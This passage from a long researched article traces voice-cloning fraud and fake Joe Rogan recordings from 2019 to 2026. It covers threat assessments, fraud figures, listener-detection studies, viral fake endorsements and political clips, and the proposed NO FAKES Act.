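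The agency's announcement exaggerated the technology. According to the announcement, as MeriTalk quoted it, criminals could make "a near-perfect voice clone" from less than five seconds of speech. Six months later, Bateman reported that a leading company claimed to need five minutes of speech for a convincing copy and got passable results from one minute. He described the voices other systems made from three seconds as "very crude".

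Mona Sedky, a Justice Department lawyer who called herself the "voice of doom", explained most clearly why criminals would want the technology. She said they had tended to avoid talking to victims because it was slow, left evidence and required a skill that many of them lacked. A foreign swindler with an accent, for example, would struggle to pass as somebody's colleague. Cloning would remove that obstacle and let criminals follow a fraudulent email with a convincing call. The thieves in the 2019 case had combined email and telephone in much this way, but the case supports her argument less strongly if one of them was simply a good mimic. Sedky also said there had been "an enormous uptick" in crimes that depend on communication, but the press reports give no figures.

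Other speakers discussed consent and the technology's benefits. Rebecca Damon of SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and broadcasters, worried that a fake recording could ruin a journalist's credibility just before an important story. John Costello of Boston Children's Hospital explained how patients losing their speech can record themselves and later use an artificial version of their voice. According to VentureBeat, Sedky thought existing law clearly covered fraud with a cloned voice, but considered it an open question whether copying a voice without permission was itself a crime. Rogan's legal position in May 2019 would therefore have been uncertain if he had wanted to object.

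The speakers proposed several defences:

- Costello suggested adding an audio fingerprint to generated speech.
- Ashish Jaiman of Microsoft said that his company let customers clone a voice only if they could show the speaker's consent, and could cut off those who misused the service.
- Neil Johnson, an adviser to DARPA, described detectors that examined caller ID and audio compression as well as the voice.
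- Patrick Traynor, an engineering professor at the University of Florida, advised people to "hang up and call them back".

Of these suggestions, only Traynor's does not depend on which software the criminal uses or on whether a detector works. He acknowledged that a state or a very sophisticated group could reroute the call.

Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University of Albany, predicted that within five years consumers would have heard enough fakes to develop "some kind of immune system". Players in Müller and Choong's listening games did not get better at catching fakes after 2021, which gives his prediction little support. But voice software improved over the same period, so listeners may have become more skilled without catching a larger share of fakes.

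Dessa's demonstration played little visible part in the workshop. VentureBeat listed the company among the makers of the most impressive cloned voices, and techyes mentioned the fake Rogan as a familiar example, but both comparisons seem to be the reporters' own. Neither article quotes a speaker who named Dessa or Rogan. Johnson cited the British chief-executive fraud and put the loss at about $220,000, but it was actually €220,000, or $243,000. Most of the panellists agreed that the telephone was the most immediate danger for consumers, which the reported theft illustrated more directly than Dessa's joke clip about chimpanzees.

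### Bateman's estimate of the threat

Bateman published his paper in July 2020, after a private meeting with more than thirty experts from finance, technology and regulation. Some ranked deepfakes among the most serious technological problems facing finance, while others thought banks' existing checks could adapt. Because few cases were known, Bateman worked through ten hypothetical crimes, four narrowcast and six broadcast, and compared each with the methods criminals already used.

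Bateman concluded that the financial threat was "low" at the time and that deepfakes did not seriously endanger the stability of healthy economies, though they could harm particular people and companies. His main reason was the effort involved, since a criminal can send one fraudulent email to every employee of several companies but has to plan a cloned call and control it personally. Existing methods were also very profitable. American businesses reported losing more than $1.7 billion in 2019 to business email compromise, the family of payment scams that includes CEO fraud. That was about 7,000 times the sum stolen from the British company. Bateman expected cloned voices to become an extra tool for the most sophisticated criminals rather than a replacement for ordinary phishing.

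This was a sensible reading of the evidence, but it depended on calls with cloned voices remaining laborious to make. Bateman recognised that the technology was changing and wrote that the key question was how much the threat would grow. He also urged banks to lead a public discussion of narrowcast fakes. He slightly overstated how neglected these fakes were, since the FTC had spent much of its January workshop on them.

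### Voice fraud since then

Losses to impostor scams reported to the FTC rose from $667 million in 2019, according to Bateman, to nearly $3 billion in 2024, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*. *Generative AI is fueling sophisticated impersonation scams* reported that the agency received nearly 850,000 complaints about such scams in 2024. But these totals cover impostors of every kind, including those who used their own voices or never spoke to the victim, so they do not show how much of the increase came from cloning. Better figures would be hard to collect from complaints alone, because a victim who did not record the call usually cannot know whether the voice was artificial.

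After the workshop, the FTC held a Voice Cloning Challenge, which offered cash prizes for ways to counter the misuse of cloned voices and had four winners. In August 2025, Consumer Reports delivered a petition from more than 75,000 people asking the agency to hold voice cloning companies accountable, according to Biometric Update's *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud*.

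Criminals have also used private calls and messages to go after things other than money. Steptoe's *AI tech evolution poses rising business and political risks* describes an FBI warning about a campaign that used the voices of senior US officials to win people's trust and then get into their personal accounts.

A later Swiss fraud resembled the 2019 case but caused a much larger loss. In January 2026, Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* reported that an entrepreneur in the canton of Schwyz had sent "several million Swiss francs" to a bank account in Asia after callers manipulated audio to sound like a business partner he trusted. The deception lasted two weeks and involved several transfers, so he had far more time to ring his partner on a known number than the British director, who had faced a one-hour deadline. The police were still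 investigating. Biometric Update relied on a brief item from the Swiss broadcaster SRF and did not explain how anyone had established that the voice was artificial.

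## Fake Joe Rogan recordings and advertisements since 2022

Telephone fraud seldom leaves a recording, but fake Rogan clips circulate in public, so fact-checkers can examine them and sometimes find their makers. The clips that have spread since 2022 appeared when companies were selling voice cloning as an online service. Customers need neither a team of engineers nor the eight hours of clean speech that Dessa used.

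### How much audio a copy needs

Dessa had expected voice cloning to become easier. In May 2019, in a passage that The Verge quoted, it wrote that RealTalk still required "technical expertise, ingenuity, computing power and data". It expected that "in the next few years (or even sooner)" a few seconds of audio would be enough to make a "life-like" copy of a voice.

Three years after Dessa's recording, one commercial service still needed minutes of speech to clone a voice. In October 2022 Play.ht, a start-up in Dubai, published a synthetic version of the voice of Steve Jobs, the late Apple co-founder. Play.ht co-founder Syed Hammad said it came from "just a few minutes" of speech and blamed its glitches on noisy recordings, according to Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Joe Rogan Chats Up Steve Jobs Over His Use of LSD*.

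The amount of audio needed to copy a voice then fell quickly. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* used the commercial service ElevenLabs to copy the voices of 220 people from their responses to two prompts each. The clips in the study averaged just over five seconds, so the service probably had about ten seconds of audio per person. *VIPBench* used another commercial tool, Cartesia's Sonic 3, to copy the voices of 100 public figures from recordings that averaged 11.6 seconds. Dessa was about right on the amount of audio, and the change took roughly five years.

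Cloning a voice also came to require less expertise. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* identifies the audio's maker as Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist. He earned $150 for it and used ElevenLabs, which sold voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

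Whether the copies are "life-like" depends on how researchers test them. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of audio each. Fifty listeners judged the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices human 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had edited breaths and background noise out of both sets, which made the comparison cleaner but removed some of the clues listeners normally have.

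Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used the same recordings and let 172 people hear each one once. The listeners classified 54% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and their confidence did not predict whether they were right.

Clones made from much shorter samples were almost as convincing. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners recognised 61% of the clones as artificial and 67% of the real voices as real. Another group heard pairs of clips without being told that any were artificial. They judged a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

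Conversation is harder to imitate than a sentence read aloud. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested clones of conversational speech by asking listeners to choose the real recording from a pair. Listeners mistook the clone for the real recording in at most 35.6% of rounds with the best system, Qwen3-TTS, and in at most 9% with three others. Random guessing would have given about 50%. The clones reproduced the voice but missed the sounds around it and the natural changes in pace and emotion.

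These weaknesses matter for a fake Rogan podcast, which has to imitate conversation, but they matter less in a single clip on social media. Dessa's phrase "anyone's voice on the planet" is harder to check because all these studies used English speech.

### Open entertainment

Play.ht made a nearly twenty-minute fake interview between Rogan and Steve Jobs, who died in 2011 and never appeared on the show. According to DeepLearning.AI's *All Synthetic, All the Time*, Play.ht generated the script with a language model fine-tuned on Jobs's biography and interviews. The two voices discuss Buddhism, LSD and throwing computers out of the window. Gizmodo's writer thought parts sounded like old clips stapled together but found the imitation of Rogan's tenor and style surprisingly good.

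Hammad told Gizmodo that his company made the podcast to show what its speech tool could do. The podcast was therefore advertising as well as entertainment, much like Dessa's recording. Play.ht called the series Podcast.ai and invited the public to suggest more guests, so it was not trying to pass the interview off as real.

A YouTube channel called "The Joe Rogan AI Experience" also disclosed its use of AI in its name. *Video showing Joe Rogan talking about Disneyland child abduction is a deepfake* (Cercone, 2023) described the channel's fictional episodes with Donald Trump and the actor Dwayne Johnson. On his genuine podcast of 1 March 2023, Rogan and his guests talked about AI-generated audio of him, including the Jobs interview.

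### The Alpha Grind advertisement

In February 2023 the TikTok account @mikesmithtrainer posted and promoted a video that used Rogan's voice to sell a supplement. In it, Rogan appears to recommend Alpha Grind, a "libido booster for men".

The ad's makers started with real footage from an episode in which Andrew Huberman, a Stanford neurobiologist, discussed ways to raise testosterone. They cut it up and added dialogue, which the real footage made easier to believe. The fake Rogan says the product is "all over TikTok" and tells listeners what to type into Amazon to find it, according to the Daily Dot.

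A Twitter user reposted the video, which drew more than five million views. Mashable's *TikTok removes viral video ad of suspected Joe Rogan AI deepfake* (2023) reported that some people who saw it there did not understand what was supposed to be wrong with it. "They created a false conversation," Huberman then replied. "We were talking about something very different."

TikTok removed the video and banned the account. By 15 February, Twitter had also disabled the viral copy after a report from the copyright owner. However, Musto (2023), in *TikTok takes down video ad of suspected Joe Rogan deepfake*, found that another upload was still available the next day.

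Huberman took part in the real conversation, so his statement is strong evidence that the one in the video was fake. The statement doesn't establish how Rogan's voice was produced. Mashable thought AI was the likely explanation but was still waiting for an expert's analysis. The video's maker is also unknown. Top Shelf Grind, which sold the product, did not immediately answer Musto's questions, and neither she nor Mashable reported how many people bought it because of the video.

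TikTok said the video broke its rule against harmful misinformation. But Musto reported that TikTok's definition of significant harm excluded "commercial or reputational harm", the most obvious harm a false endorsement does to the supposed endorser, so the rule was an awkward fit. Twitter acted on the copyright in the footage. Rogan's company would have had no such claim if the cloned voice had been put over somebody else's footage.

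### Rumours, politics and lost labels

Other clips have used Rogan to spread sensational stories. In autumn 2023 a video showed him describing a child's abduction into a secret tunnel at Disneyland. Anaheim police told Cercone, of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that they were not investigating any such case. Rogan's lips did not match the words, and he was wearing a "Rumble in the Jungle" T-shirt that he had last worn on a show in March, seven months before the supposed abduction. Cercone could not identify the video's maker, but found it on a YouTube account that also had a video of Rogan saying Starbucks ordered staff to misspell customers' names.

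Such clips were common by April 2024. Abels (2024), in *Clips of Joe Rogan talking about sea monsters*, searched TikTok for Rogan's name with a few of the topics and found dozens that seemed to be AI-generated. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid examined one for her. He noted that Rogan appeared only briefly and out of sync, and that the background music was a standard way to confuse software that detects artificial voices. After he separated the voice from the music, his analysis classified it as AI-generated with high confidence.

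Some false stories about Rogan don't use a cloned voice. After the Maui wildfires, YouTube channels posted videos whose titles and thumbnails claimed that he had confronted Oprah Winfrey about the disaster. Winfrey had never been on the podcast, but Snopes found that one of the videos had more than 228,000 views.

The political clips often began as jokes. On 26 October 2024 the comedian Danny Polishchuk posted a video in which Kamala Harris, then running for president, tells Rogan that Trump is "literally Adolf Hitler". At the end a fake Trump approves the message and asks viewers to subscribe to "Danny's perfect content". Campabadal Graus (2024) reported in *Harris hasn't appeared on 'The Joe Rogan Experience' podcast* that a Threads user presented the clip as breaking news the next day, without a disclaimer. Polishchuk confirmed to her that he had used AI.

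His own post was not very clearly marked either. It also began "BREAKING NEWS", and viewers had to recognise his name or watch to the end to get the joke. The timing made the clip more believable, since Rogan had just interviewed Trump and had been talking with Harris's campaign about an interview. Check Your Fact's *Video Of Kamala Harris Calling Trump 'Hitler' On Joe Rogan's Podcast* reported more than four million views of the video on X, but many viewers may have known it was a joke.

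In a clip from Australia, an AI-generated imitation of Rogan's voice attacked the foreign minister, Penny Wong, as a "swamp creature". Its maker posted it on TikTok with the tag "AI-generated". Tariq (2025) found, in *AI-generated Joe Rogan voice attacking Foreign Minister Penny Wong shared online*, that somebody then put it on Facebook without the tag, shortly before the federal election of 3 May 2025. The voice still said "Hello TikTok!", so a careful listener could tell that the clip came from elsewhere. But it also said "I'm Joe Rogan", and nothing in the quoted script disclosed the imitation.

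The tag was attached to the TikTok post, so it was lost when anyone uploaded the recording elsewhere. Dessa's spoken "Joe Fauxgan" introduction was part of the recording, which made it harder to lose by accident. An inaudible marker in the audio would be even harder to lose, but only some people making fakes would use tools that add one.

The same thing seems to have happened in 2026 with a video in which Rogan considers refusing to commentate on an Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) event at the White House. According to Media Bias Fact Check's *Did Joe Rogan say he may refuse to commentate a UFC event* (2026), the creator had labelled the video as AI-generated, but by early June people were sharing the claim as fact. Rogan had criticised the idea of holding the event outdoors, so the false claim went only a little further than his real opinion and was much harder to dismiss than a claim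 about sea monsters.

### Why people copy Rogan

The obvious reason to clone Rogan's voice in 2019 was the amount of audio his podcast supplied, as Vice pointed out at the time. That advantage has shrunk, because almost anyone with a short video online has now published enough speech to clone. The archive still lets people choose a calm or excited sample of his voice, and find footage of him with a suitable guest, as the makers of the Alpha Grind video did.

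Rogan's format also makes him easier to fake, because he sits at a microphone and gives his opinion on almost anything. NPR's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (2026) reported that fakes of late-night television hosts are in some ways easier to create than those of other celebrities, and described new ones of Jimmy Kimmel commenting on the news while he was on his summer break. Viewers expect a talk-show host to comment on the latest story, so a fake comment doesn't seem out of place.

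The subjects of the fakes also suited Rogan. Abels noted that he had really discussed Egyptian artefacts supposedly found in the Grand Canyon, and had interviewed an astronaut about living on the ocean floor. The New York Times wrote that promoting a libido-boosting coffee "wouldn't be completely out of character" for him, in a passage that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 481* reproduces. Advertisers are attracted by his audience, which Mashable put at more than ten million listeners per episode. A genuine endorsement would probably have been very expensive.

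None of these news reports and fact-checks connects the clips to RealTalk, which Dessa never released. Play.ht used its own synthetic voices. The tools behind the Alpha Grind and Disneyland videos are unknown, but commercial services were available by then, so the videos could have been made without a leak of Dessa's model. The later coverage mentions Dessa only as a precedent. Cercone listed its 2019 recording among earlier fakes, and *All Synthetic, All the Time* called its clips "the first of a parade of fake celebrity voices". Dessa's choice of Rogan may have given others the idea of imitating him, but neither Cercone nor *All Synthetic, All the Time* offers evidence of this.

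### Rogan's own mistakes

Rogan has also been fooled by a fake video himself. In September 2025 he told his guest, the comedian Tim Dillon, about a video of Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, dancing in a T-shirt with an obscene anti-Trump slogan. Rogan's producer, Jamie Vernon, found the clip and said it was fake. Rogan replied that "it's got to be real" and jokingly accused Vernon of being a "plant", according to NDTV's *Joe Rogan Falls For Fake AI Video Of Governor Tim Walz* (2025).

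A TikTok user had put Walz's face on another man's body and posted the video on 6 August. Rogan corrected himself because somebody else in the studio had checked it. He admitted during the show that he "fell for it, too" and explained that he believed Walz was "capable of doing something dumb". Rogan knew about deepfakes first-hand, because Dessa had cloned his voice six years earlier, but he still believed a video that confirmed what he already thought of Walz.

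In March 2026 many people made the opposite mistake and took a genuine video for a fake. During the war with Iran, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Some viewers claimed to see six fingers on his hand in a televised briefing and concluded that the footage was AI-generated. On 15 March he posted a video from a coffee shop, joking about the rumours and holding up both hands. Doubters said his coffee should have spilled. IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* reported that Grok, the chatbot on X, wrongly called the video a deepfake.

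The evidence that the video was real is strong. The café published its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, matched the beams and shelves in the video to earlier footage of the room. GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their analysis but established that a screen on the counter showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as doubters had said.

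Rogan's part in this is less well documented than his mistake about Walz. Question Everything released a podcast episode about the affair, *A Video So Real It Looks Fake* (2026), whose description includes "the world's biggest podcaster" among the people whose thinking the lie had affected. This almost certainly means Rogan, though the description does not name or quote him. It suggests that the rumour influenced him, but does not show whether he called the video fake, repeated somebody else's doubts or only asked about them.

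*Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (Citizen Lab, 2026) quotes Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the lab, as saying that Netanyahu having to prove he was alive "shows that the risk cuts both ways". Netanyahu wanted people to believe the video, and the people spreading the rumour benefited from calling it fake, which differs from the usual form of the liar's dividend.

### Remedies for an impersonated person

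People whose voices are cloned can report a clip to the platform, but its removal depends on the platform's rules and on someone finding each copy. A copyright claim works only if the fake contains footage or audio that the person owns. United States law on copying a voice still depends largely on the state. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to McDermott (2026) in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*. Platforms would have to remove unlicensed copies, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), and could be liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). This liability would matter in cases like the Disneyland video, where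 nobody could find the maker to sue, but it would also give platforms a reason to delete doubtful cases, including satire such as Polishchuk's. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argued in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms. In mid-July the bill was awaiting consideration by the full Senate, according to Siler (2026) in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*.
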